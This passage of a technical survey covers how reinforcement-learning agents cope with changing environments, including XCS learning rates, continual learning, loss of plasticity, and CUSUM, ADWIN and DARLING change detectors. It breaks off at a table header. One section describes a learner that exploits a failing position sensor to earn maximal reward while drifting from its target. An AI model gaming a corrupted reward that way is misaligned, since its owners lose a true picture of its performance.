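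Reichhuber and Tomforde write, on the contrary, that the XCS population stores only the best actions. Hansmeier's account fits the standard algorithm better, since that algorithm bases a rule's fitness on how accurate its prediction is, whether the prediction is high or low. But it updates a rule for a poor action only when the agent tries that action. In the flipped problem, the old action's prediction falls towards 0 while the other's stays at 0, so a purely greedy agent would keep choosing the old action. If the agent tries both equally often, the old action's prediction is 512 and the other's 488 after three updates each. After four, they are 410 and 590, and the agent switches to the correct action although both predictions are still far from right.

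In tasks with several steps, a change also takes time to affect the earlier rules. Each rule learns from the prediction for the next situation, so the effect of a changed payoff at the end of a path moves back by one rule per run. On a path of 18 moves, the rule for the first move is not affected until the eighteenth run.

### The speed of absorption

After k updates, a fraction (1 − β)^k of the error caused by a sudden change remains in the prediction. With β = 0.2, a prediction of 1,000 whose true value is now 0 falls to 44 after 14 updates. Those updates take 14 steps if the situation occurs at every step, but 14,000 if it occurs once in 1,000 steps. The cooling agent described earlier, which collected about 300 samples a day, would need about 47 days to complete 14,000 steps.

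Steady drift produces a steady lag. If the true payoff x moves by v between updates, the gap just before an update obeys

gap(t+1) = (1 − β)·gap(t) + v

and settles at v/β. At β = 0.2 the prediction lags five updates behind. For a situation that occurs once in 1,000 steps, that is 5,000 steps' worth of drift.

A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the prediction noisier. If each payoff has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the prediction settles at βσ²/(2 − β). The table assumes a drift of 1 per update and a noise standard deviation of 100.

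| β | Updates until less than 5% of a jump remains | Lag under drift | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 58 |

A rate of about 0.07 minimizes the squared lag plus the variance. It gives a typical error of 24, compared with 34 at β = 0.2, but the agent then needs 42 updates to absorb a sudden drop. No fixed rate suits both a noisy, slowly drifting payoff and a jump. An agent that detected a jump could raise the rate temporarily, but standard XCS has no such adjustment.

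Drift and noise also make it harder to evolve compact rules. At β = 0.2, a drift of more than 2.5 per update keeps the error estimate above the threshold of 10. Then no rule counts as accurate and subsumption stops, although less inaccurate rules can still have higher fitness.

### Experiments with XCS after a change

Hansmeier tested XCS on problems that changed once. In the 11-bit multiplexer, the first three bits give the address of one of the other eight bits, which the agent must output. After 30,000 steps, Hansmeier swapped two of the address bits, which made half of a fully learned set of rules wrong, and continued for another 15,000 steps.

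The experiment compared four ways of deciding when to explore. The best one here explored each situation with a probability proportional to the average error of the rules that matched it. After the swap, its exploration rate rose to just over half, about the share of situations that had changed, and its accuracy dropped less than that of the other three. Its overall score was 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.972 in the version without a change.

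In a small maze whose goal moved after 3,000 runs, all four strategies recovered. In a second maze with a single long path, the strategy that had done best on the multiplexer scored 85 steps per run, compared with 13.6 for the best alternative. It had also failed in this maze before the goal moved. These scores give more than half their weight to the last quarter of each period, so they mostly measure final performance and barely reflect losses just after the change. Hansmeier also tuned the exploration settings automatically on the same changes used in the test. A designer can seldom do this for a real machine, because its faults haven't happened yet. Exploring more when errors rise is also a mild form of detection, even though it raises no alarm.

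Stein, Rudolph and colleagues simulated a hardware failure in *Self-learning Smart Cameras*. Two cameras learned to turn and zoom to spot as many new objects as possible on two neighbouring conveyors. After 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one camera failed and the other had to cover both conveyors. The remaining camera recovered very quickly with XCS but improved only slowly with Q-learning, which stored a separate value for each of 1,944 combinations of position and movement. Over 30 runs, the average reward was 0.40 for XCS and 0.31 for Q-learning. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to generalisation, because one XCS update revises the prediction for many similar positions.

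Both learners used β = 0.6, the value that worked best for Q-learning in trials of the same scenario, including the failure. At that rate, four updates remove 97 per cent of a jump. The surviving camera's reward recovered after the failure, but its prediction error rose sharply and stayed high to the end, which Stein and colleagues attribute partly to the randomness of the rewards. The experiment is good evidence that XCS can absorb a sudden loss of hardware when the remaining parts are in constant use. It is less informative about slow wear, which neither study simulated.

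### Situations that seldom occur

The figure of 14,000 steps for a rare situation assumes that a suitable rule exists and survives. Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla, in *Mining Imbalanced Data with Learning Classifier Systems*, show that this assumption can fail even when the environment doesn't change. They trained XCS on the 11-bit multiplexer with few inputs whose answer was 1. With up to 16 common cases for each rare one, XCS learned both kinds perfectly. At 32 to 1 it still learned both, after two million steps. At 64 to 1 it recognised fewer than a fifth of the rare cases, and at higher ratios it classified every input as common.

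With 128 common cases for every rare one, two rules that matched every possible input made up 751 of the 800 copies in one run. According to Orriols-Puig and Bernadó-Mansilla's theory, XCS should identify such rules as inaccurate up to a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. One reason it doesn't is the learning rate, β = 0.2. A single rare case lowers the prediction from 1,000 to 800 and raises the error to 160, but the error falls back below their threshold of 1 after 33 common cases. At a ratio of 128 to 1, the rule therefore counts as accurate about three quarters of the time.

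Lowering β to 0.002 improved the estimates but not the recognition of rare cases. The genetic algorithm also runs less often in rare situations, so the rules for them have few offspring while rules for common situations fill the population. A robot's emergency manoeuvre or a plant's behaviour in extreme heat may therefore have no accurate rule left to update. The agent may then never learn the new payoff, rather than just learning it slowly.

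### What evolution loses

A population that has converged on a good solution has little variety left for finding another. Suppose every member is the same string of 20 bits, and after a change the best string differs from it in three bits, with no benefit from changing only one or two. Crossover has no effect because the parents are identical. With a mutation rate of 4 per cent per bit, the chance that an offspring has exactly the right three changes is 0.04³ × 0.96¹⁷, or about one in 31,000. At 15 per cent, it is about one in 4,700. But the higher rate leaves only 4 per cent of offspring as exact copies of the current solution, compared with 44 per cent at the lower rate, so keeping it permanently high would damage a solution that still works.

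In 1990, Cobb proposed triggered hypermutation, which raises the mutation rate sharply only when the performance of the best solutions declines, and lowers it again afterwards. The method does not respond if the current solution keeps its score while a better one appears elsewhere, for example because a new tool makes another way of working faster.

In 1992, Grefenstette proposed replacing part of the population in every generation with randomly generated newcomers, called "random immigrants". This needs no trigger, but it requires extra evaluations even when nothing changes. That matters little in a simulator, but on a real machine, evaluating each newcomer means running an untested policy.

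Another method re-evaluates stored solutions at intervals and compares the new scores with the old. If the problem has no noise, any difference proves that the environment has changed. If it has noise, the comparison needs a statistical test. In either case, the method misses changes that affect none of the stored solutions. These methods come from research on evolutionary optimisation, which has developed largely apart from work on concept drift. *Evolutionary model building under streaming data* notes that surveys of evolutionary computation in dynamic environments make little reference to machine learning on data streams, and that most reviews of data streams leave out evolutionary methods.

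XCS retains more variety than a population that converges on one string, because it needs rules for many different situations. But it reproduces only rules that match situations that occur, while it deletes rules from the whole population. Suppose the genetic algorithm runs once every 25 steps in a population of 800, adding two copies and deleting two others. If all copies are equally likely to be deleted, only 37 per cent of those for a situation that has stopped occurring remain after 10,000 steps, and fewer than 1 per cent after 50,000. The actual deletion rule slows this loss somewhat, since it tends to delete copies from large action sets. Still, an agent that controls a heating system through a long summer may have few winter rules left in October, and covering will then fill the gaps at random unless the old rules were stored in some memory.

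### The case for learning that never stops

Most current work on absorbing change uses neural networks or other value functions instead of evolving rules. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. They use Abel and colleagues' definition, in which a problem requires continual learning if the best agents in it never settle on a fixed policy. A checkers program that has solved the game does not need to keep learning, but they argue that most real environments are too complex for an agent to represent or explore fully, so no policy within its reach is optimal and it can always improve.

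They identify four sources of change after deployment. Three are kinds already described: the agent's own actions (a recommendation system, for instance, gradually shifts its users' tastes), outside changes in dynamics, and new goals. The fourth is situations that training did not include, including rare events with very bad outcomes.

The argument applies only to what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent still receives a reliable reward signal. They suggest that engineers ask whether such a signal exists, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three hold, keeping the policy fixed lowers performance.

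This is a strong argument against freezing a policy forever but a weaker one against detecting changes. Behdin and colleagues object to making people decide when the agent may learn, but they accept that retraining counts as continual learning if the agent triggers it by itself. A detector inside the agent could trigger the retraining.

### Ride matching and code completion

Their two commercial cases are software services. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns online which driver to send to which passenger. Each assignment moves a driver, which changes the options for later assignments, and demand varies with the time of day, the season and local events. Behdin and colleagues report that, by Lyft's own account, the system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million. Before the full release, Lyft measured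 the effect by alternating between policies in live operation.

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Every one and a half to two hours, its developers release a new model, collect users' responses to it and update it again. Their new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted suggestions 28 per cent more often.

Both cases show that continual learning can run at a large scale. Neither figure shows how much of the gain came from continuing to learn, since an agent that learned from real users for a month and then stopped might have achieved much of it. Conditions are also unusually good for continual learning. Cursor Tab's daily requests outnumber the cooling agent's daily samples by more than a million to one, and a bad suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, while a bad command to a chiller may damage equipment.

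### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues simulate wear in a small environment called the Rusting Pendulum. The agent applies a torque to a hinged rod and earns more reward the closer the rod is to standing upright and still. A damping term −b·θ̇, where θ̇ is the rod's angular speed, resists the motion. The coefficient b grows roughly with the square of time, with some noise, to imitate rust in the joint, so the agent needs more and more torque to lift the rod.

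The learner used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, with seven possible torques and a fixed learning rate of 0.1. It ran for a single episode of 250,000 steps with no resets. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but not on the rusting one. There, copies made when friction was low had not learned the torques needed for high friction, and their performance fell while the learner stayed close to the best achievable level. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues give these results only as graphs and mention that tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap.

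The comparison favours absorption because friction grows gradually, the agent uses the joint at every step, and the reward comes from the rod's true position. Frozen copies are also a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include a policy that estimates friction from recent movements or one that starts retraining when its predictions go wrong. The Rusting Pendulum is good evidence that an agent should keep learning rather than stay frozen when a part wears steadily, but it doesn't show whether the agent should also monitor the wear.

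### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A learner with a constant β can in principle keep adapting forever, but deep neural networks often can't. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the two-thousandth, about the level of a linear model. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become worse at learning. Reinforcement learning agents showed a similar decline, including a simulated four-legged robot walking on ground whose friction changed at intervals.

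This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. The network may still score well on its current task but fail to adapt to the next change. An engineer who relies on the network to absorb changes without detecting them may therefore not discover the problem until that change happens.

Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity with continual backpropagation, which steadily resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. It resembles Grefenstette's random immigrants, since both add variety to a system that has converged. Lyle and colleagues found in the same year that plasticity loss has several independent causes. No single remedy prevented it in every case, but combining layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, with weight decay, which keeps the connection weights small, was highly effective. Behdin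 and colleagues report that Adam and RMSProp, two of the most common training algorithms, were unsuitable for adapting learning rates in a simple continual task.

They attribute such difficulties to current solutions rather than to the problem itself. That distinction is sound, and the remedies seem promising. But anyone who wants to leave a network learning on a machine for ten years has to choose among current solutions, and the experiments so far have used simulated tasks and image collections, which don't test how a network copes with a decade of hardware wear.

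### When the reward comes from a failing sensor

A worn sensor can corrupt the reward. Suppose a cart should stay at position 0, and its reward is minus the square of its measured position. The sensor wears and starts to read 0 whenever the cart is more than 2 units away. The cart then gets the maximum reward beyond 2 units, while small jolts near the target keep its reward slightly lower. A frozen policy that keeps the cart near the target never enters the faulty region, but a continual learner may find it while exploring and learn to stay there. The faster it learns, the sooner the fault spoils its policy, even as its reward rises.

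Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal, so they limit their position to rewards that can be trusted. They also discuss agents that model missing rewards, but say this remains an open problem in their general setting. Untrustworthy rewards are a large exception for deployed hardware, because somebody has to keep checking the sensor against other evidence, which is a form of detection.

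### Where absorption is enough

Absorption works best for a part in constant use. If a joint moves ten times a second and each movement gives the learner an update, a learning rate of 0.2 removes over 95 per cent of a sudden change in 1.4 seconds. A gradual increase in friction hardly matters, because the learner is only half a second behind the wear. The reward must still measure what the owner wants, the agent must be able to tolerate a few failures, and its rules or network must be able to represent the new behaviour. Under those conditions, an alarm would add little to the agent's performance.

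A part that acts twice a year would need seven years for the same 14 updates. No learning rate solves this if each update requires a collision. Absorbing change also fails when the rules for a condition have disappeared, when a network has lost its plasticity, or when new equipment requires commands outside the agent's set of actions.

A learner that successfully adapts to wear can also delay a repair, as a policy with memory can, and it may wear out a failing gearbox faster by pushing it harder. Behdin and colleagues advise engineers to monitor performance, data drift and safety limits while the agent learns, and to keep a fallback policy ready in case the agent behaves unexpectedly.

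## Statistical tests for a change in rewards and dynamics

A detector needs a number that stays near a known level while the environment is unchanged and moves away from it after a change. The agent's reward is the most obvious choice, but it also varies by chance, so an engineer has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm. A better test can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it.

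Tests are easier to compare if we convert each reading to z, the number of standard deviations by which it is worse than the normal mean. If rewards normally average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reward of 7 gives z = 1.5.

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single standardized reading exceeds 3. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, false alarms occur about once in 741 readings. After the mean worsens by one standard deviation, each reading has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 3, so the alarm takes an average of 44 readings.

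### The cumulative-sum test

The delay is long because the rule uses one reading at a time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, combines the evidence from many readings. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, derives it from a comparison of two hypotheses. Suppose z has mean 0 before the change and mean δ after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The logarithm of how much more likely a reading is under the second hypothesis is

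−(z − δ)²/2 + z²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Dividing by δ leaves z − k, with k = δ/2. Before the change these terms average −δ/2, so their sum would sink lower and lower, and a later change would first have to make up the deficit. The test therefore never lets the sum fall below zero:

S ← max(0, S + z − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, and h = 5, a run might look like this:

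| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

If the change happened at reading 4, the alarm comes six readings later, although no single reading was close to 3. The position of the last zero also estimates when the change occurred. Here the estimate is reading 3, which is one reading too early but still useful for deciding which data to trust.

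Standard tables give an average of 931 readings between false alarms for these settings, and an average delay of 10.4 readings for a shift of one standard deviation. An approximation by Siegmund gives nearly the same values and works for other thresholds. With b = h + 1.166, the average number of readings between false alarms is about

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²)

and replacing k by k − δ turns this into the average delay after a shift of δ. In 1986, Moustakides proved that no other test detects a shift of δ sooner with the same false alarm rate, if k = δ/2 and the readings are independent.

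An agent that makes 50 decisions a second would have a false alarm every 19 seconds at h = 5. Raising the threshold solves this at little cost:

| h | Steps between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 930 | 19 seconds | 10 steps (0.2 seconds) |
| 10 | 141,000 | 47 minutes | 20 steps (0.4 seconds) |
| 15 | 21 million | 4.9 days | 30 steps (0.6 seconds) |
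| 20 | 3.1 billion | 2 years | 40 steps (0.8 seconds) |

Each additional unit of h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only two steps to the delay. These figures are for a test that detects only deterioration. Adding a second sum with the same settings to detect improvements halves the time between false alarms.

The two-year figure assumes normally distributed readings, but real sensor data seldom follow the normal distribution so far into the tails. A loose connector that produces one reading of z = 30 each day would set off the detector daily, even at h = 20. Capping z at 3 prevents this, because an alarm then needs at least nine readings. The single-reading rule detects very large shifts faster than CUSUM, and Bourazas notes that engineers often run both.

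### Slow wear

Wear is harder to detect than a jump because the shift is small at first. Suppose a gear wears so that the mean of z rises steadily by one standard deviation over 30 days. With k = 0.5, the sum still falls on average until the shift passes half a standard deviation on day 15, but chance runs of high readings trigger an alarm before then. With h = 20, Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of 2.6 days if the shift stays at its day 4.5 level, and 10 hours if it stays at its day 6 level. The alarm therefore typically comes after about five days, compared with 0.8 seconds for a jump of one standard deviation.

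A smaller k makes the detector more sensitive to wear. With k = 0.05 and h = 164, the time between false alarms is still two years, but the detector flags wear after about a day, when the shift is only 0.03 standard deviations. The delay for a sudden shift of one standard deviation increases to 3.5 seconds, which is acceptable on most machines.

However, such a detector also responds to anything else that moves the mean by 0.03 standard deviations. A warm afternoon could do this, and so could an error in the reference mean, which is typically off by about that much when estimated from 1,000 independent readings. If the error makes healthy readings look worse than normal, the detector will raise an alarm within hours on a machine with no wear.

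A reference that keeps updating avoids some of these alarms but can hide the wear. If the detector compares each reading with the previous day's average, the difference due to wear never exceeds about a sixtieth of a standard deviation, however worn the gear becomes. To detect slow wear, engineers need a fixed record of the healthy machine that is long enough to include its ordinary variations.

### Adaptive windows and Bayesian detection

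CUSUM requires a known normal level and a guess at the size of the shift. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, needs neither. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, the detector keeps a window of recent readings and checks, after each new one, whether the average of an older part differs from that of a newer part. For readings between 0 and 1, a difference counts as a change if it exceeds

ε = √( ln(4n/q) / (2m) )

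where n is the length of the window, q sets the tolerance for false alarms, and m = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) for parts of length n₁ and n₂. When the test finds a change, it drops the old part.

With q = 0.002 and a window of 2,000 readings split in half, a failure rate would have to change by 12 percentage points for the test to detect it. With 200,000 readings, 1.4 points would be enough. The window grows while nothing changes, so the test becomes more sensitive, and it can still detect a large jump from a short recent part of the window. Slow wear is still hard to detect because the older part may already contain some of it.

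Bayesian change-point detection keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change and updates these probabilities with every reading. It requires an assumption about how often changes occur, such as a one in 1,000 chance at any given step. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading adds 0.5 on average to the logarithm of the odds for a change at that step. Since ln 1,000 is 6.9, about 14 readings bring the odds to even. A designer can weigh the resulting probability against the cost of stopping the machine, but its accuracy depends on the assumed rate of change and the assumed distributions.

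### Rewards that depend on one another

All these figures assume independent readings, but successive rewards are rarely independent. A robot that picks up a heavy box earns less at every step until it puts the box down, so one heavy box produces hundreds of low rewards. A CUSUM test counts each of them as separate evidence of a change.

Bourazas quantifies the effect for a test designed to have 200 readings between false alarms. The actual interval falls to 38 if half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, and rises to 743 if successive deviations tend to alternate in sign to the same degree. The usual remedy is to use data from the unchanged process to fit a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones, then test the prediction errors, which are nearly independent.

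If a task has separate episodes, the policy is frozen and each episode starts afresh, whole episodes are independent even though the rewards within them are not. An engineer can therefore compute one number per episode and apply CUSUM to the series. The total reward is the simplest choice but often a poor one, because a few very variable rewards can hide changes in the rest.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a fault lowers the mean of each by 1. Their total falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of 10.05, so the shift is 0.2 standard deviations. Weighting each reward by the inverse of its variance (0.01 and 1) raises the shift to 1.0 standard deviation. The delay of a well-tuned test is roughly proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the shift in standard deviations, so the weighting makes detection about 25 times faster.

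When the rewards also depend on one another, the best weights are Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is their covariance matrix and d is the expected pattern of losses. A wrong guess at d can make the weighted sum less sensitive than the plain total. If the fault affects only the noisy reward, for example, the weighted sum shifts by 0.01 standard deviations and the plain total by 0.1. Σ is also hard to estimate, because an episode of 1,000 steps has 500,500 distinct variances and covariances. In practice, the engineer would first average the rewards over longer blocks.

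The engineer can also set the threshold h without assuming a normal distribution. To do this, the engineer draws recorded healthy episodes at random to form many series, runs the detector on each series, and chooses the h that gives the desired false alarm rate. Drawing whole episodes preserves the dependence within each one. This method works only if the recorded episodes cover the conditions that the healthy machine will meet in use.

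### What rewards and value errors can reveal

Reward measures what the owner wants, and testing it for changes requires no model of the environment. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) traces the idea to 2010 work on traffic control, in which Salkham and Cahill used moving averages of rewards to detect changes. A decade later, Canonaco and colleagues combined a hypothesis test with a CUSUM-style layer and reset part of the learning algorithm after an alarm.

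However, feedback can compensate for a fault so that the reward changes little, as with the cart whose score worsened by only 4 per cent when its motor lost 20 per cent of its effect. Hinder and colleagues similarly object that detectors monitoring a predictive model's loss cannot in general find changes that leave the loss unaffected. Tests on reward have the same limitation, and they will also miss a new tool that the agent could use to earn more reward but does not.

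Value-prediction errors are a more immediate signal. Many agents learn a value V(s), the return they expect from state s, and after each step they can compute

e = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error e measures how much better or worse a step went than expected. For example, a robot crosses a corridor of 20 cells with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting. With n moves left, the value is −n, so a successful move gives e = −1 − (n − 1) + n = 0. If a wheel slips and the robot stays in place, e = −1. The first slip therefore shows up in e immediately, whereas the average total reward only falls from −20 to about −22 if one move in ten fails.

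If the policy is frozen and its values are exact, temporal-difference errors average zero whatever happened before them, and successive errors are uncorrelated. This removes the correlation over time that is the main cause of repeated false alarms in a series of rewards, although the size of the errors may still vary from state to state. Learned values are never quite exact, so some states will have errors that are consistently positive or negative. If the agent keeps learning, it also removes the evidence of a change from the errors as it adjusts its values.

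The values of untried actions can also change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe a method by Li and colleagues that tests recorded data for changes in the optimal Q-function, which gives the best achievable return after each action in each state. The method then uses the detected change to choose which data to learn from. It is useful before retraining, but it detects changes too late to protect a machine while it runs.

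### Testing transitions directly

Observed transitions provide the most direct test of the dynamics. For each state and action, the agent can count how often each next state follows. Suppose the gripper that normally drops one part in twenty starts to drop one in ten. To detect this increase, CUSUM uses x = 1 for a drop and x = 0 for a success, and a formula that Bourazas gives for such counts sets k at 0.072. Each drop then adds 0.928 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.072. On average, the sum falls by 0.022 per grip before the change and rises by 0.028 per grip after it, so detection takes dozens of grips.

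If the state fully describes the situation, a policy update does not affect these proportions, so the test can run while the agent learns. Unlike a fall in reward, the test can also show which state and action the change affects.

Testing each combination of state, action and step separately takes a lot of data. An environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode has 800 combinations. Each needs one test for its reward and ten for its possible next states, which makes 8,800 tests. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm over the whole run, the chance of at least one false alarm is below 0.9 per cent. But each test needs its own data, and some combinations may hardly ever occur. With continuous states, exact repeats are too rare for the agent to rely on counts, so it has to test the errors of a prediction model instead.

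### Sequences of behaviour

Tests can also compare whole sequences of visited states. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a string of symbols and measures its distance from a reference string. One such measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If a robot normally visits dock, aisle, shelf and dock, an extra stop in the aisle gives a Levenshtein distance of 1. The method needs neither rewards nor a model of the dynamics.

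Lee and Shim tested ten such measures in a maze of 25 cells, where a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and to each side 10 per cent of the time. They added increasing amounts of random noise to these probabilities, generated 1,000 episodes under a fixed policy, and compared the distances with those from the unchanged maze. They tested eight changed conditions, four with a deterministic policy and four with a random one. Three of the ten measures detected all eight changes, and the least sensitive detected five.

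No measure gave a false alarm in ten comparisons without a change. This is limited evidence, because a test at the usual 5 per cent level would give no false alarms in ten independent comparisons 60 per cent of the time. The distances did not grow steadily with the size of the change. With the deterministic policy, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 in the original maze and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 at the four increasing noise levels. A significant difference can therefore show that the dynamics changed but not by how much, and a threshold on distance alone would miss the change at the second noise level.

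Their second experiment used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They raised gravity from 3.0 to 4.4 in steps of 0.2 and trained a new network for each value before comparing episodes. Most measures showed significant differences between many neighbouring values, but those differences could come from the training runs as well as gravity. At a gravity of 3.0, the average Levenshtein distance was about 253 in this experiment and about 400 in the separate test without a change. That gap is much larger than the gaps between neighbouring values of gravity. The maze is the more relevant test because a deployed agent keeps the same network when gravity or friction changes.

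Because any policy update also changes the sequence of states, the method suits frozen agents much better than learning ones.

### One model for each condition

An agent can't tell from a single alarm whether it has met the new condition before. According to Lee and Shim, da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2006 that an agent could detect a change of context from differences between predicted and actual rewards. An agent can also keep a separate model for each condition, switch to the one that predicts best, and create a new one when none predicts well.

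Switching is a comparison between models, so CUSUM can handle it. For each stored model i, the agent updates

G_i ← max(0, G_i + log( P_i(s′, r | s, a) / P_current(s′, r | s, a) ))

and switches when one of these sums exceeds a threshold. Suppose a robot arm rises 10 centimetres per command with a light load and 8 with a heavy one, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. After the load becomes heavy, each command adds 0.5 on average to the sum for the heavy model. It takes about 14 commands to exceed a threshold of 6.9, at which point the recent data are 1,000 times more likely under the heavy model.

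Deciding whether to create a new model requires a different test, which checks the best existing model's own errors. If an even heavier load lets the arm rise only 6 centimetres, the comparison correctly favours the heavy model over the light one, but it doesn't reveal that the heavy model is still wrong by 2 centimetres every time. This makes the heavy model's average squared error twice what noise alone would cause. If the check is too strict, noise leads to more and more near-identical models, while a check that is too lenient lets one model average several conditions.

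Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also mention a recent method by Dick and colleagues that detects and labels task changes by comparing distributions of experience. Stored models are most useful when conditions recur, such as a robot arm's loads or a lift's rush hours. They help less with wear, because worn parts rarely return to an earlier condition.

### DARLING

The methods described so far test whatever data the agent happens to produce. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds regular test episodes to ensure that there are data for every part of the problem. It can wrap any standard learner for tasks of T episodes with H steps each. It assumes that the dynamics and rewards change suddenly N times and stay fixed in between, and that the agent knows neither N nor when the changes occur.

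In the version for a finite set of states, the method works as follows:

1. In ordinary episodes, the learner acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. It uses these data only to detect changes and never to train the learner.
3. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps a record of the rewards and of which next states occurred.
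4. After each new entry, it tests whether the record fits two different means, one before some point and one after, much better than a single mean.
5. If any test raises an alarm, the agent finishes the episode, resets the learner and deletes all the records.

Random actions are necessary because a good policy avoids inferior actions and would otherwise collect almost no data about them.

A second version handles very large sets of states by assuming that rewards and dynamics are linear functions of d known features, so the agent doesn't have to test every state. After each reset, the agent acts at random for a calibration period. For each step of the episode, it then selects the d state-action pairs it visited most often. In later test episodes, whenever it reaches a state in one of these pairs, it takes an action paired with that state. If the features of the selected pairs are linearly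 independent, any change in the underlying parameters must alter the reward or dynamics of at least one pair.

### What the regret guarantee means

Gerogiannis and colleagues measure performance by dynamic regret, the total reward lost in comparison with an agent that always uses the best policy for the current conditions. For the finite version, with S states and A actions, they prove that the regret grows no faster than

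√(S·A·H³·N·T)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this rate on every problem of the kind. The best earlier guarantee that they accept for an agent with no knowledge of N grows with T^(3/4).

With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 5 changes and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the formula gives a regret of 100,000 over 50,000 episodes, or 2 per episode out of a possible 10. Over 5 million episodes with the same 5 changes, it gives 0.2 per episode. This improvement requires changes to become rarer over time. If the environment changes once every 10,000 episodes for as long as the machine runs, N grows in proportion to T and the formula still gives 2 per episode.

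The guarantee depends on two main assumptions: random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability p at each step, and changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data. The first assumption is doubtful for many machines. If reaching a state takes ten correct choices in a row, each from four actions, random behaviour reaches it about once in a million attempts. Random actions may also damage the machine.

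The second assumption is stricter than it may appear. In the finite version, the agent spends a fraction

α = √(c·S·A·H) / (2√T · (log T)²)

of its episodes on tests, where c is 1 at the start and increases by 1 with each reset. In the example with 50,000 episodes, this is one test episode in 2,618 until the first reset. That makes 20 test episodes and 200 random actions over the whole run, for 400 combinations of state, action and step. If p is 0.05, collecting 30 samples of a single combination could take about 6.3 million episodes.

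The experiments ran for 50,000 episodes in ten simulated environments, with up to about 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes. DARLING earned the highest cumulative reward in every scenario, including those with gradual drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these experiments violated the assumptions, so the theorem cannot explain the results. The rival methods also used different learners, and DARLING's own learner was not tested without the detector, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage came from detecting changes.

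### Detecting change from excess regret

The main alternative with the same aim is MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. It checks whether the learner is losing more reward than the theoretical limit for a fixed environment, and restarts the learner if so. Because it doesn't test rewards or transitions directly, it avoids thousands of separate tests and, in principle, restarts only for changes that affect performance.

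Gerogiannis and colleagues raise two objections, the first of which is practical. They calculate that MASTER's tests can't raise an alarm in problems with a finite set of states until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes have passed. At one episode per second, that would take about 30 times the age of the universe.

Gerogiannis and colleagues' second objection is to the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER runs copies of the learner over periods of different lengths and uses independent random draws to decide when each copy starts. One step of the proof considers only the start times before the current block of episodes ends, and treats the draws as if this restriction made no difference. But when a block ends depends partly on which copies ran in it, and therefore on the draws. They believe the error cannot be repaired and invalidates the bound.

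These criticisms come from the designers of a competing method, who had already questioned MASTER's practicality in 2025. The practical objection doesn't depend on whether the proof is correct. A regret bound describes how losses grow over very long runs, and a method with an excellent bound can still be useless over the lifetime of a machine.

### Change among cooperating agents

When several agents learn together, each agent's environment keeps changing because it includes teammates that are also learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested detectors in a simulation of this kind. A speaker sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the matching landmark. Both agents received the same reward and kept learning throughout.

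Each run lasted 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers either changed the colours of the landmarks or began rewarding the agents for reaching a different landmark. They compared three detectors. The first applied a statistical test to the raw return of each episode. The second smoothed the returns over eight episodes before applying the same test. Their own method, called Patterns of Past Rewards, smoothed the returns and then calculated how much the smoothed values fluctuated. The table shows averages over three runs for each kind of change.

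| Detector | False alarms before the change | Delay after a new reward rule | Delay after new colours |
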